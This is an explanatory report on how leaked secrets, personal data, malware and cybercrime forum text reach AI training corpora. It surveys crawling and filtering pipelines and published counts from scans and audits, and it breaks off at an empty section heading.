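# What AI models learn from criminal and stolen material in their training data

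## How does criminal material get into a model's training data?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text, called a token. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and longer stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a corpus, a collection of text and code that now runs to trillions of tokens. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by showing it example answers and rewarding it for answers that people or automatic graders rate highly.

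Developers choose post-training material with some care, but most of the pretraining corpus comes from the open web. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, points out that the corpus is far too large for anyone to write, label or review by hand. The web contains leaked passwords, stolen customer records, malware (software that damages or hijacks computers), scam pages and forum posts by professional fraudsters. Some of this material ends up in the corpus, usually without anyone deciding to include it.

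### From web page to corpus

A programmer might publish a blog post on connecting an application to a database and forget to remove the real password from the sample code.

The post's route into a model usually starts with Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has copied public web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. In November 2026 it released 2.2 billion pages. Its crawler, CCBot, draws on a database of known addresses (about 25 billion in August 2023, according to Baack) and takes more pages from sites with high harmonic centrality, a measure of how well connected a site is. For a site x, this is the sum of 1/d(y, x) over every other site y, where d(y, x) is the fewest links someone would have to follow to get from y to x. Addresses the crawler has not visited lately get extra points. The score doesn't depend on what a page is about. The crawler may well fetch the post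 if the programmer's blog is on a popular platform, but probably won't if hardly anyone links to the site.

The archive stores the page's HTML, the code behind what a reader sees. Software called an extractor then removes menus, styling and hidden elements and keeps what it classes as the main text. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 82.7 TiB of compressed raw pages but only 5.7 TiB of extracted text. The choice of extractor affects which pages reach the training data. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extractors over the same crawl data and applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived, 61% did so with only one of the three. One extractor, jusText, usually deletes tables, so a table of leaked records might reach one developer's corpus and not another's, even though neither developer made any decision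 about leaked records.

Then come the cuts. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data along with its models, gives the count at each step in *Olmo 3* (2025):

| Step | Web documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
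| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Final pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

Much of the shrinkage comes from removing copies, as expected when about half of each crawl consists of addresses Common Crawl has fetched before. Before the final step, a classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles question-and-answer text and chatbot conversations, and the developers draw more heavily on the pages that score high.

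Nearly all of these tests concern form. The programmer's post would pass them, password included, because it is a tidy English tutorial. Developers filter content in different ways. *Olmo 3* and *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes an English web corpus, use blocklists of spam and adult sites. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) blocks known malicious domains, and the pipeline in *K2-V2* (2025) removes personal data.

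The remaining text goes into pretraining along with text from other sources. In the Allen Institute's mix, 76% of the tokens came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code on GitHub, the public code-hosting site. Malware that someone posts as a GitHub project can therefore enter the training data without passing through a web crawl.

Few developers document their data this fully. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 used a filtered version of Common Crawl. For some of the others, the developers disclosed too little to tell. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers, still describes Common Crawl as foundational for most language models.

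### What Common Crawl leaves in, and what it misses

Common Crawl's policy is mostly not to remove criminal pages from its archive. Its director told Baack that a researcher measuring hate speech needs the hate speech to be there, and that "it's sort of up to the downstream user to do content classification". The same reasoning applies to crime. Common Crawl lists internet security research among the archive's uses, and researchers who study phishing need the archive to include phishing pages. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, restates the aim as a dataset that represents the open web.

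Common Crawl makes an exception for spam. In 2011 it argued for keeping even that, because people who build spam filters need examples. It later changed course, partly because linked junk pages can trap the crawler until most of a crawl is one seller's advertisements. In 2025 it also began to publish labels for the quality and subject of its pages, which help developers filter the data but do not remove any pages.

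Baack objects more to how developers use Common Crawl's archive than to the archive itself. Most developers reuse a handful of ready-made filtered versions, whose creators concentrated on removing pornography and boilerplate and left in many other kinds of harmful text. Common Crawl's director thinks the people who use the archive should remove harmful text themselves. That seems fair for an archive with thousands of academic users, but it protects a model only if its developer filters the data. Baack suggests that Common Crawl could at least require developers to disclose that they used the archive.

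Correcting a page on the live web doesn't change copies made earlier. *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), a reply to an article in *The Atlantic* about publishers' removal requests, explains that Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication. Instead, it drops the page's address from later crawls and from its search tools. If the programmer deletes the password from the post, the old copies still contain it and become harmless only when the programmer changes the password.

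The crawler also misses a lot. According to Skrenta, it opens only public pages, never logs in, doesn't go behind paywalls, and obeys robots.txt, a file in which site owners tell crawlers which pages not to visit. It therefore can't read forums that show their threads only to registered members. It probably misses most dark-web sites too, because they run on networks such as Tor, which ordinary crawlers don't connect to. Common Crawl also cuts pages off at 5 MiB (1 MiB before March 2025), so a dump of a million stolen records would lose most of its length.

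Material from closed places reaches the open web when people repost it or when journalists and researchers quote it, and some offenders write for the open web in the first place. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) gives a public guide to buying drugs on dark-web markets as one example of criminal content. People who assemble corpora can also add material by hand. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* recounts, for example, that The Pile, a widely used corpus, included a collection of books from file-sharing networks.

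### Four origins

The material is easier to think about when sorted by who made it and how it became public:

- Secrets that their owners exposed by mistake, such as the password in the blog post.
- Data that somebody stole and then published. In July 2012 a group calling itself D33DS Company posted about 450,000 usernames and passwords from Yahoo Voices, a publishing platform.
- Text and code that offenders wrote. The source code of Mirai, malware that took over home routers and cameras in 2016 and used them to flood websites with traffic, is on GitHub.
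- Attack material that defenders and researchers wrote. Metasploit, a toolkit that dates from 2003, lets security testers try known attacks on the systems they are checking.

Both the harm and the remedy depend on where the material came from. An owner can cancel an exposed key, but the victim of a breach can't change a leaked date of birth. A model can learn much of the same technique from a security tester's toolkit as from offenders' own writing, but the offenders' writing may also convey things the toolkit lacks, such as a tone or an attitude to victims.

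Where material appears also affects how likely it is to enter a corpus. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, loaded 10 million websites and found 1,748 exposed keys to services such as cloud storage and payments, many of which stayed up for months or years. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports that 84% of them were in JavaScript files, which hold code that a page loads alongside its text. Common Crawl mostly saves only the HTML, and text extractors discard scripts, so a corpus of web text should miss most of those keys. A password in the visible text of a tutorial is more likely to be included because it is part of the HTML and is not in a script.

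Real cases can be hard to classify. EternalBlue is an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, in this case one in Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency developed it, and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked it. The makers of the WannaCry ransomware used it in May 2017 to lock up computers for payment, and security testers now have their own versions. The solution is to classify each document rather than the exploit itself. The leaked file is stolen data, WannaCry's code is offenders' work, and a tester's module or an analyst's write-up is defenders' work, even where they all contain the same lines.

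Mimikatz, a program that recovers passwords from a Windows computer's memory, is hard to classify because it began as research but criminals later used it. The French programmer Benjamin Delpy found the flaw it exploits and released the tool in May 2011, after Microsoft had played the problem down. By September, intruders had used it in an attack on DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued security certificates. Classifying programs by their later use would count a great many security tools as malware.

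A news story about a breach contains criminal material only if it quotes the stolen records, and then only the quoted lines count. Software has trouble making this distinction. Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft sorted pages by intent, separating "toxic" pages that promote or enable harm from "topical" ones that discuss it. Most of their classifier's false alarms were pages that only reported an incident.

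The same team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label a million pages each from raw Common Crawl and two filtered versions. Toxic pages about illegal activity made up 0.8% of the raw sample and 0.9% of the sample from FineWeb, a popular filtered version. Topical pages, which discuss illegal activity, rose from 0.6% of the raw sample to 2.4% of the FineWeb sample. Nearly a quarter of the toxic labels for illegal activity disagreed with human judgement, in a test set with only 21 such pages, so the difference between 0.8% and 0.9% is too small to be meaningful. The fourfold rise in topical pages is more likely to be real, and it makes sense because quality filters remove shopping pages and keep news and law.

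### What a model can take from the text

A model trained on criminal or stolen text may memorize an exact string, learn a fact or skill, or acquire a habit or disposition. Researchers need a different kind of evidence to establish each of these.

A model trained on a blog post that contains a password might later reproduce the password character for character, which is called memorisation. To prove memorisation, the output must match text in the corpus and be too unlikely to have been produced by chance. A long random key meets the second condition, but "123456", the most common password in the world, does not. Memorisation is more likely when the training data contains several copies of the same text, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of openly licensed text, gives this as one reason for removing near-duplicates.

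A model can learn a fact or a skill without memorizing the exact wording of any text. It can learn from reports on Mirai that the malware spread among cameras and routers, and it can learn to write a similar program from enough code. Researchers can test for this knowledge with newly worded questions and tasks, but the results won't show where it came from, because textbooks, news stories and the malware itself contain overlapping information. To trace the source, researchers need to compare two models whose training differed only in the suspected text.

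A model can repeat habits from its training data without being asked to. If thousands of tutorials write a password directly into the code, a model may do the same for a user who only asked for a database connection. Researchers can detect this by counting how often it happens across many ordinary requests that do not mention security. If the same model can explain, when asked, why the practice is dangerous, the cause is not a lack of knowledge.

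A disposition is what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. For example, a model that handles a shop's orders might come across customers' card numbers and be able to misuse them. What it does in one such case is weak evidence of a disposition. Researchers would want to see the same tendency in situations very unlike the training text, and to compare the model with one that never trained on that text. They would also want to know whether the tendency persists after post-training, since few people use a base model directly.

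Some results are much weaker evidence of a model's disposition than they seem. Mendu and colleagues gave six base models the openings of web passages and let them continue. When the opening was toxic, the result was toxic 76% of the time. But pretraining teaches a model to continue with the same kind of text, whether the opening is toxic or part of a recipe. The grader also judged the opening and continuation together, so a toxic opening itself made a toxic verdict more likely. The result was toxic 12% of the time when the opening was harmless or merely discussed a harmful subject. This figure is more informative, though the researchers had cut each passage at the point where a toxic continuation seemed most likely.

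## How many working passwords and how much personal data are in the corpora?

The most widely quoted count of passwords in training data comes from Truffle Security, whose program TruffleHog searches for passwords and keys left in code. The company had noticed chatbots advising programmers to write keys directly into their code, and wondered whether the models had learned this from the code and text they trained on. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports the company's findings from Common Crawl's December 2024 archive.

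### The scan of Common Crawl

Many of the finds were API keys, long strings that a program sends to an online service in place of a username and password. Truffle Security used 20 servers to unpack the archive's 90,000 files and run TruffleHog on the contents. TruffleHog finds strings that match the format of a known type of key, then tries each one on the service it belongs to. Truffle Security counted only live secrets, meaning strings that the service accepted.

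The login test matters because a string's format alone is poor evidence that it is a working key. When Demir and colleagues ran the same program in their survey of websites, it flagged about 2 million possible keys, and the services accepted fewer than one in a thousand. Nearly all the rejects were harmless strings, such as tracking codes, that happened to look like GitHub tokens. Others were real keys that their owners had already cancelled.

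TruffleHog found 11,908 live secrets of 219 kinds in the Common Crawl archive, spread over 2.76 million web pages. Leon puts the archive at 2.67 billion pages, so about one page in a thousand contained a live secret. Some press reports, such as HackSignal's *12,000 API Keys Found Exposed in LLM Training Data Raising Security Concerns*, give the number of pages with secrets as 2.76 billion, which is more than the archive holds.

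Far more pages contain secrets than there are distinct secrets because websites repeat their keys. Leon found 63% of the secrets on more than one page. One key to WalkScore, a service that rates how walkable an address is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Some software firms put the same key in every client's site. On average, each secret appeared on about 230 pages, and there was one distinct secret for every 220,000 pages in the archive. The one-in-a-thousand figure is therefore a fair guide to how often a crawler comes across a live key, but not to how many owners have exposed one.

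Keys to Mailchimp, a marketing email service, were the most common, with nearly 1,500 different ones. An attacker could use them to send convincing fake messages in a company's name. One page contained 17 live Slack webhooks, addresses that let a program post into a company's internal chat. The site's chat box sent visitors' messages to different channels by topic, and the developers had written all 17 addresses into the page.

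The total excludes secrets that had stopped working by the time of the scan, and Leon reports that strings resembling secrets were far more numerous than live ones. A dead key no longer gives access to anything, but a model can learn the same bad coding practice from it. Truffle Security has since worked with the most affected services to cancel or replace several thousand keys, so fewer are live now.

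### How many of the secrets reach a model?

TruffleHog scanned the raw pages, including scripts, rather than the extracted text that goes into most corpora. Leon traces the Mailchimp keys to HTML forms and JavaScript snippets, which extraction usually removes. Common Crawl's *December 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2024) lists 80.92 TiB of compressed raw pages and 7.37 TiB of extracted text, so more than nine-tenths of the volume that Truffle Security scanned is missing from the text version.

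Leon did not scan the text version, so the number of live secrets in it is unknown, but it is probably much smaller than 11,908. Most of those left would be in visible text, like the password in the programmer's blog post, and removing duplicate pages would cut the number of repeats.

Demir and colleagues also criticise the scan for covering only saved pages, which means it misses keys in scripts that a browser loads afterwards. In their own survey, only about 5% of exposures were in the HTML that a site sends first. This is a serious gap for measuring how many keys are exposed on the web, but it hardly matters for training data, because the corpora come from the same saved pages.

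They also object that Leon did not separate keys that should be private from keys that companies publish on purpose. Some services issue keys that only identify a customer for billing, and a website has to include them in its pages. These keys pass the login test, but exposing them does little harm. Leon doesn't report how many of the 11,908 were like this, so the number of dangerous secrets is lower than the total by an unknown amount.

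Google's keys show how hard the distinction can be. For more than a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Maps were safe to put in a web page. Then it let the same keys open Gemini, its AI service, whenever a project's owner switched Gemini on. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* describes a scan of the November 2025 Common Crawl archive that found 2,863 live Google keys with this extra access. An attacker could use them to read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini or to run up the owner's bill. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports that the archive contains 2.29 billion pages, which works out to about one such key for every 800,000 pages.

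One of the keys belonged to Google and had been on a product's public website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed. Google first replied that the behaviour was intended. In December 2025 it accepted the report as a bug and began blocking the exposed keys. A developer cleaning a corpus in early 2023 would have had no reason to remove a key that Google described as harmless.

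The two Truffle Security scans don't show whether the problem is growing, because the later one looked for a single kind of key and the earlier one for hundreds. *Secrets That Survive Everything* cites a larger count by the security company Intruder, which found about 42,000 exposed tokens in some 5 million live web applications in December 2025. But Intruder searched JavaScript files, so few of those tokens would reach a corpus of web text.

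Secrets may enter training data more directly through code corpora, since their developers don't strip out the code. *Secrets That Survive Everything* also describes an earlier survey of public GitHub projects that found thousands of exposed keys, passwords and tokens across millions of saved changes. A code corpus usually takes only the current version of each file, so it would miss secrets that programmers have since deleted but include the rest unless its developers filtered them out.

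### Was the archive in DeepSeek's training data?

Leon wrote in the title of a February 2025 article that the secrets were in the training data of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The dates rule this out for the models DeepSeek had released by then. Common Crawl collected the pages between 1 and 15 December 2024 and published the archive on 18 December. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December, after nearly two months of pretraining. Its R1 model, released on 20 January 2025, was built from V3's base model without a new pretraining run.

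The article makes a weaker claim than its title. Leon writes that Truffle Security can't see companies' private datasets and chose Common Crawl because popular models, including DeepSeek's, train on it. Earlier archives probably contained many of the same keys. About 1.6 billion of the pages in the December archive were at addresses the crawler had visited before, and the keys that Demir and colleagues tracked stayed exposed for a year on average. So DeepSeek's corpus may well have contained live secrets, but Leon has no count of them. DeepSeek could have trained later models on the December archive itself.

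### Identity documents, CVs and faces

The most detailed search for personal data was in CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that researchers released in April 2023 for training models that connect pictures with text. They took the image addresses from Common Crawl archives of 2014 to 2022 and published them with a program that downloads the images. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million samples, in April 2025.

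The researchers used software to read text in the images and flag names, numbers and keywords. Because the software often mistook random digits for identity numbers, they then looked at flagged images themselves. They found driving licences, passports, birth certificates, US Social Security numbers, and credit cards showing the holder's name and security code. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. The researchers do not estimate how many identity documents the whole collection contains.

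The researchers estimated the number of CVs. A keyword search produced 3,634 images they could download, of which 805 showed a legible CV or cover letter that wasn't an obvious fake. For 168 of these, they found the person online, with at least three matching details such as job title, city and year of graduation.

The sample is a thousandth of CommonPool and contains 168 CVs, which gives an estimate of 168,000 for the whole dataset. Another random sample would have given a slightly different count, and the 95% margin of error for a count of k is roughly 1.96 × √k, or about 25 when k is 168. Multiplying by a thousand gives a range of about 142,600 to 193,400, and the lower end matches the researchers' headline figure of at least 142,000. They also give a wider range, 136,000 to 200,000, because they made several estimates at once and any of them could be off by chance.

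These ranges account only for sampling error. The true number of CVs is probably higher, because the search missed CVs that didn't use the expected words and left out people with no public profile. If all 805 plausible documents were real, the total would be about 800,000. The researchers also couldn't inspect about a fifth of the images in the sample because they failed to download. But these are counts of images, not people, and the same CV sometimes appeared on several sites. Of the 168 matched CVs, 112 gave a street address, and some listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

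CommonPool's creators tried to protect people's privacy by running a face-detection program over the images. The download program blurs every detected face unless the user turns blurring off. In their test, the detector found about 91% of faces. Hong and colleagues checked it by running Amazon's face detector, Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. Rekognition detected faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and confirmed human faces in 854. The others were drawings or mistakes.

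Each image in this smaller sample represents 128,000 in CommonPool, so 854 images become about 109 million. The headline figure of 102 million is again the lower end of a 95% range, and the wider range is 100 to 119 million. Most of the missed faces cover fewer than 400 pixels and would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, which scales up to nearly 7 million. The original detector had found faces in about 25,000 of the same 100,000 images, so it missed only a few percent of the images with people in them, but in a dataset of billions that still amounts to about a hundred million images.

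Blurring also doesn't remove the location that many cameras store inside a photograph's file, and CommonPool's download program saves that information. About 102,000 images in the 0.1% sample had a location field. Hong and colleagues extracted the field again for 5,000 of them and found exact coordinates in 28.6%, which would mean about 29 million images across CommonPool have them.

### "Publicly available" as a legal test

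Developers often defend web scraping by saying the data was already public. Privacy laws in California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information. The European Union's data protection law has no such general exemption, and it requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, wherever the company found it.

Hong and colleagues argue that the American exemption is much narrower than it sounds. For material that people post themselves, both state laws require a company to have a reasonable basis for believing that the person lawfully made it public. The researchers think a company can't form that belief when its program copies billions of items without checking who posted each one or why. California's exemption also excludes information shared with a restricted audience. Both states exempt "widely distributed media", but the researchers read this as covering news and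 similar publications, not everything a search engine can find. On their reading, a stolen database posted on a forum is plainly outside the exemption because nobody lawfully made it public.

The argument is strongest for stolen records and for copies that other people made. Hong and colleagues traced one military document with a Social Security number to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it. A scraper that finds only the copy cannot distinguish a document its owner put online from one a thief did.

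The argument is weaker for a news story or a CV that a job-seeker has put on a public page. The researchers accept that some of CommonPool may be exempt for this reason, and a company could argue that it has a reasonable basis for trusting whole categories of site without checking every page. The researchers also want legislators to explicitly exclude indiscriminately scraped data from the exemption, which suggests the present wording is open to dispute. California's law covers businesses of a certain size, so it probably doesn't apply to the academics who compiled CommonPool, though it could apply to a large company that trains a model on the dataset.

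### Sensitive facts about named people in Japanese text

Japanese law has no equivalent exemption, so information from newspapers and the internet remains protected. The law also has a stricter category for facts that could expose someone to discrimination, such as illness, disability, religious belief or a criminal record. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) looked for such facts in 2.61 million texts from a Japanese corpus built from Common Crawl. Unlike Truffle Security, the study searched extracted text, which is much closer to what a model trains on.

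The search began with names because earlier work had found that names make up more than 96% of the personal data that software detects in two English corpora, C4 and The Pile. A program found people's names in 1.06 million of the texts. Two small language models then checked those texts for sensitive facts about identifiable people, and both flagged 2,373 of them. After a larger model checked these and some corrections were made by hand, 1,216 remained.

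The largest groups were medical history (377 texts), disability (316) and criminal proceedings (143). Another 65 concerned sexual orientation or gender identity, which the researchers recorded although the law doesn't list them. Excluding those 65, about one text in 2,300 contained legally sensitive information about a named person. At that rate, the full corpus of 184 million texts would include roughly 80,000 with such information. Two people who checked the main groups by hand judged about 90% of the labels correct.

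The real number is probably several times higher. One of the small models flagged 72,262 texts on its own, and 11 of the 100 that the researchers checked contained sensitive information. At that rate, there would be nearly 8,000 such texts, or about one in 330, though a sample of 100 leaves a wide margin (roughly 4,000 to 14,000). The final count left out most of them because it included only texts that both small models flagged. The method also misses people identified only by an address or an account name.

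### Stolen, or exposed by mistake?

None of these researchers found a stolen record among the items they counted. Leon attributes the live secrets to developers who wrote keys into their own or their clients' pages, so nearly all of the 11,908 were exposed by mistake or, as with billing keys, on purpose. A few could be stolen keys that someone else posted, but the scan didn't check for that.

It is often impossible to establish where the personal data in CommonPool came from. Many of the identity documents were on image-hosting sites, and Hong and colleagues couldn't tell whether their owners had uploaded them or they had come from a breach. Most of the CVs probably came from job-seekers who wanted employers to read them. The clearest case of a leak that the researchers mention is that of someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier collection that overlaps heavily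 with CommonPool. One of LAION's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

Minamoto and colleagues don't report where their texts came from, but the mix of subjects hints that few were leaked records. Only 9 of the 1,216 texts contained test results and 42 described medical treatment, the kinds of information a hospital breach would release. Words such as "sport" and "tournament" helped their software recognise texts about disability, which sounds more like coverage of disabled athletes than leaked files.

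Breach dumps are lists of accounts and passwords that thieves publish after breaking into a company. Nobody appears to have published a count of them in a general training corpus, though researchers do deliberately train specialised models on them. *MoPE* (2025) describes a password-guessing system that uses lists from several breaches, including the 2009 breach of RockYou, a maker of social-network apps, which exposed millions of users' passwords. In *Leaking LoRa*, Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025) fine-tuned a model on customer-service messages mixed with RockYou passwords to test whether it would reproduce the passwords. Both papers confirm that anyone can obtain the lists, but neither shows that a crawler has collected them or that a developer has accidentally trained a general model on them.

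The corpora very likely contain fragments of password dumps, because security testers keep lists of common leaked passwords on GitHub and articles about breaches quote examples. Complete dumps are less likely. The best-known RockYou file has about 14 million passwords and takes up more than 130 MB. Common Crawl's old page limit of 1 MiB would have cut it to about 100,000 passwords, less than 1% of the total. A long column of passwords also looks nothing like prose, so the usual filters for symbols and repetition would probably remove what was left.

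## How much malware, exploit code and offenders' own writing is there?

Malware and offenders' forum posts are whole documents, unlike a leaked password, which is usually one line in an otherwise ordinary page. Researchers look for these documents with antivirus scanners and content classifiers. The counts differ widely, mostly because the two methods measure different things.

### Malware scans of The Stack

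BigCode, an open collaboration, compiles The Stack, a large corpus of public code for training programming models. It checked version 2 for malware using ClamAV, a free antivirus program (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*). The scan covered 654 million files, including source code, notebooks and programmers' discussions of bugs and proposed changes. ClamAV flagged 59,442 files (0.009%), and BigCode removed them.

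ClamAV compares each file with a large collection of signatures, which are records of something distinctive in malware that analysts have already found. A signature may be a fingerprint of the whole file, which changes if anyone alters a single character, or a sequence of bytes that survives small edits. A match is good evidence that a file contains something analysts have seen before, but a file with no match could still be malware that nobody has reported. BigCode added signatures from another supplier, SaneSecurity, and left out those with a high risk of false alarms, which makes the count more reliable but lower.

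One signature for malicious VBScript, a Windows scripting language, produced 11,876 detections. Two of the ten most frequent signatures were for spam. About seven in ten flagged files were plain text, HTML, JavaScript or VBScript, which looks like malware that attackers email or plant in web pages. Python isn't among the ten most affected languages, and the tenth had 547 flagged files. Version 2 had about 57 million Python files, so the scanner flagged fewer than one in 100,000 of them.

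The scanner probably missed a lot of malicious source code. For *Towards the Detection of Malicious Java Packages* (2022), researchers submitted 2,886 known malicious software packages to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through more than 70 antivirus programs. On average, only 2% of the antivirus programs flagged a given Python package, and 1% flagged a given JavaScript package. The highest detection rate was 18%, for Ruby packages. Some packages that no program flagged had been public knowledge for more than five years.

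BigCode removed only 654 malicious files from version 1.2 of The Stack. Removals rose ninety-fold in version 2, which is about four times as large, so size alone doesn't explain the rise. Licence rules may explain part of it. According to *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023), version 1.2 contains only code with a permissive licence. Version 2 also accepts code with no licence, and people who post malware probably seldom attach one. A more thorough scan could also account for much of the difference.

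BigCode did not scan the documentation, Stack Overflow answers or academic papers that it added to the training data. A signature scan would have revealed little about them, since a program's signature doesn't match an article explaining how the program works.

### "For educational purposes only"

Masud (2024), in *Unveiling A Hidden Risk*, looked for projects whose developers describe them as malware. Many GitHub projects, or repositories, offer attack tools with a note saying they are for educational purposes only. Masud searched for that phrase and found 35,200 repositories from 2008 to June 2023. About 22,200 had both a description and a readme, a project's introductory page. Masud gave these texts to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and asked it twice whether each repository was benign, malicious or in between.

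GPT-3.5 labelled 9,294 repositories malicious both times. The largest group was 1,071 keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types. Masud puts the malicious share at about 26% of all 35,200 repositories, but that total includes 13,000 that were never given to GPT-3.5. Of the repositories it was given, it labelled 42% malicious. Masud checked 100 of the flagged repositories by hand and agreed with 85 of the labels, which implies that about 7,900 of the 9,294 are correct (roughly 7,200 to 8,600, given the small sample).

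GPT-3.5 received only the project owners' descriptions, not the code, so Masud's figure is weak evidence of how many of the programs work. The figure also doesn't separate offenders from defenders, because a security student's demonstration keylogger and a criminal's keylogger with a disclaimer can have nearly identical readmes.

### Why the scanner and the classifier disagree

If a student writes a new keylogger in Python and describes it honestly in the readme, ClamAV will probably miss it because no analyst has written a signature for it, but a classifier that uses the description will flag it. The opposite can happen when someone uploads a copy of their hacked homepage to GitHub without noticing the malicious script inside. ClamAV may recognise the script, but the classifier will label the upload as just a personal homepage.

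Classifiers also raise false alarms because harmless programs do many of the same things as harmful ones. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a detector for malicious packages on PyPI, Python's public software library. The detector flagged 144 of the 64,348 packages uploaded over about five weeks, and reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious. Most of the false alarms were test demos that made web requests or ran commands. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reports the same problem with detectors that check "skills", which are add-on instructions and code for AI agents. One detector flagged the official installation command for SDKMAN, a programmers' tool, because an attacker could in theory compromise the site it downloads from.

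The confirmed rate on PyPI, about one package in 570, is much higher than the rate in The Stack. But attackers target PyPI because programmers install software directly from it, so its rate is weak evidence of the rate on GitHub as a whole.

The Stack scan counts files, while Masud counts repositories, which can contain one file or thousands. If each of Masud's 7,900 repositories had ten malicious files, the total would be 79,000, which is more than ClamAV found but only about 0.01% of the files BigCode scanned. Malware is probably a tiny share of public code by either count, though there are thousands of examples for a model to learn from. Neither count includes code that is insecure by mistake, which is much more common.

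### Security and hacking sites in web text

No published audit of C4, FineWeb or Dolma, three widely used web corpora, appears to count hacking or fraud forums by domain. *What's in the Box?* (2021), an early audit of Common Crawl, looked for hate speech and sexual content. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) sorts the websites in one corpus by subject, but groups hacking with alcohol and profanity. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million entries, which are nearly all adult sites but include 42,445 phishing and malware links. In a test, the list matched 0.73% of 832 million pages, but that figure covers every category on the list.

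Mendu and colleagues classed 0.7% to 0.9% of the pages in each corpus as promoting illegal activity, and about a third of those pages concerned hacking. So roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of all pages may promote hacking. This excludes tutorials on ethical hacking, which they class as discussion. The estimate is shaky because the test set behind their labels was small.

Mahara (2025), in *Cybersecurity Data Extraction from Common Crawl*, found security sites by their links instead of their content. The aim was to build a training corpus, Alpha-Root, for models that specialise in security. Mahara started with Common Crawl's map of links between websites, which has more than 100 million domains and 1.8 billion links. An algorithm called Leiden divided the map into communities by looking for a grouping with high modularity, Q:

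Q = (1/2m) × Σ (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m)

The sum runs over pairs of domains i and j in the same community. A_ij is 1 if the two domains are linked and 0 otherwise, k_i is the number of links domain i has, and m is the total number of links. The term k_i k_j / 2m is roughly the number of links the pair would have by chance, so Q is high when the sites in each community link to one another more often than they would by chance. Mahara used a list of known security sites to identify the security community.

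Common Crawl's archives contained more than 70 million pages from these sites. Downloading them all would have taken at least a month, so Mahara kept only those that also appear in FineWeb-Edu, a part of FineWeb that a classifier selected for educational value. This left 2.87 million documents from 15,240 domains, with about 3 billion tokens, or roughly 0.2% of the approximately 1.3 trillion tokens in FineWeb-Edu at its release. After Mahara removed duplicates, only 684,000 documents remained.

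Of the domains, 9,250 also appear in Primus, a security corpus built by selecting pages with a content classifier, so the method seems to find security writing reasonably well. But Mahara doesn't report how much of that writing comes from criminals. Security companies and news sites link to each other but may avoid linking to a fraud forum, which would leave the forum outside the community. The educational filter probably removes a lot of forum chatter too.

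### How large are the underground forums?

Researchers who study cybercrime keep their own archives of forum posts. The largest well-known one is CrimeBB, which has about 110 million posts by 6 million members of 36 forums, according to *Can We Unmask the Underground?* (Hassane Amadou, Fouad and Motii, 2026). The table shows three CrimeBB forums and two other archives.

| Forum | Posts | Period |
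|---|---|---|
| HackForums | 42.5 million | January 2007 to September 2024 |
| Cracked | 3.0 million | April 2018 to June 2023 |
| BreachForums | 0.7 million | March 2022 to September 2024 |
| Nulled | 3.5 million | January 2015 to May 2016 |
| XIN | 1.3 million | February 2005 to August 2025 |

If the average post has 50 words, which is only a guess, CrimeBB contains about 5.5 billion words. Even if all of it got into a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, it would be less than 0.2% of the text.

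Much of this writing never reaches a web crawler. XIN, a Russian and English hacking forum, admits members only by invitation or for a fee. *Crime VIP* (Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2026) describes how the researchers copied it using a single account from an industry partner. Administrators might have banned the account if they noticed it loading years of old threads at high speed, so the researchers made their program browse at a human pace. The copying lasted from July 2020 to August 2025, and they still couldn't access some restricted sections. Common Crawl's crawler never logs in, so it can't collect threads like these. An English-only corpus would also leave out most of XIN, since 72% of the posts are in Russian.

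Some open forums are easier to copy because visitors can read them without an account. Closed material can also leak. The Nulled archive, for example, exists because someone published the forum's database, including its members' private messages. But a leaked database, like a password dump, is unlikely to enter a training corpus whole.

Mischinger and colleagues note that serious criminals tend to gather in closed forums, while large open ones attract many beginners. The offenders' writing in training data is therefore probably skewed towards beginners.

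### What forum members say openly

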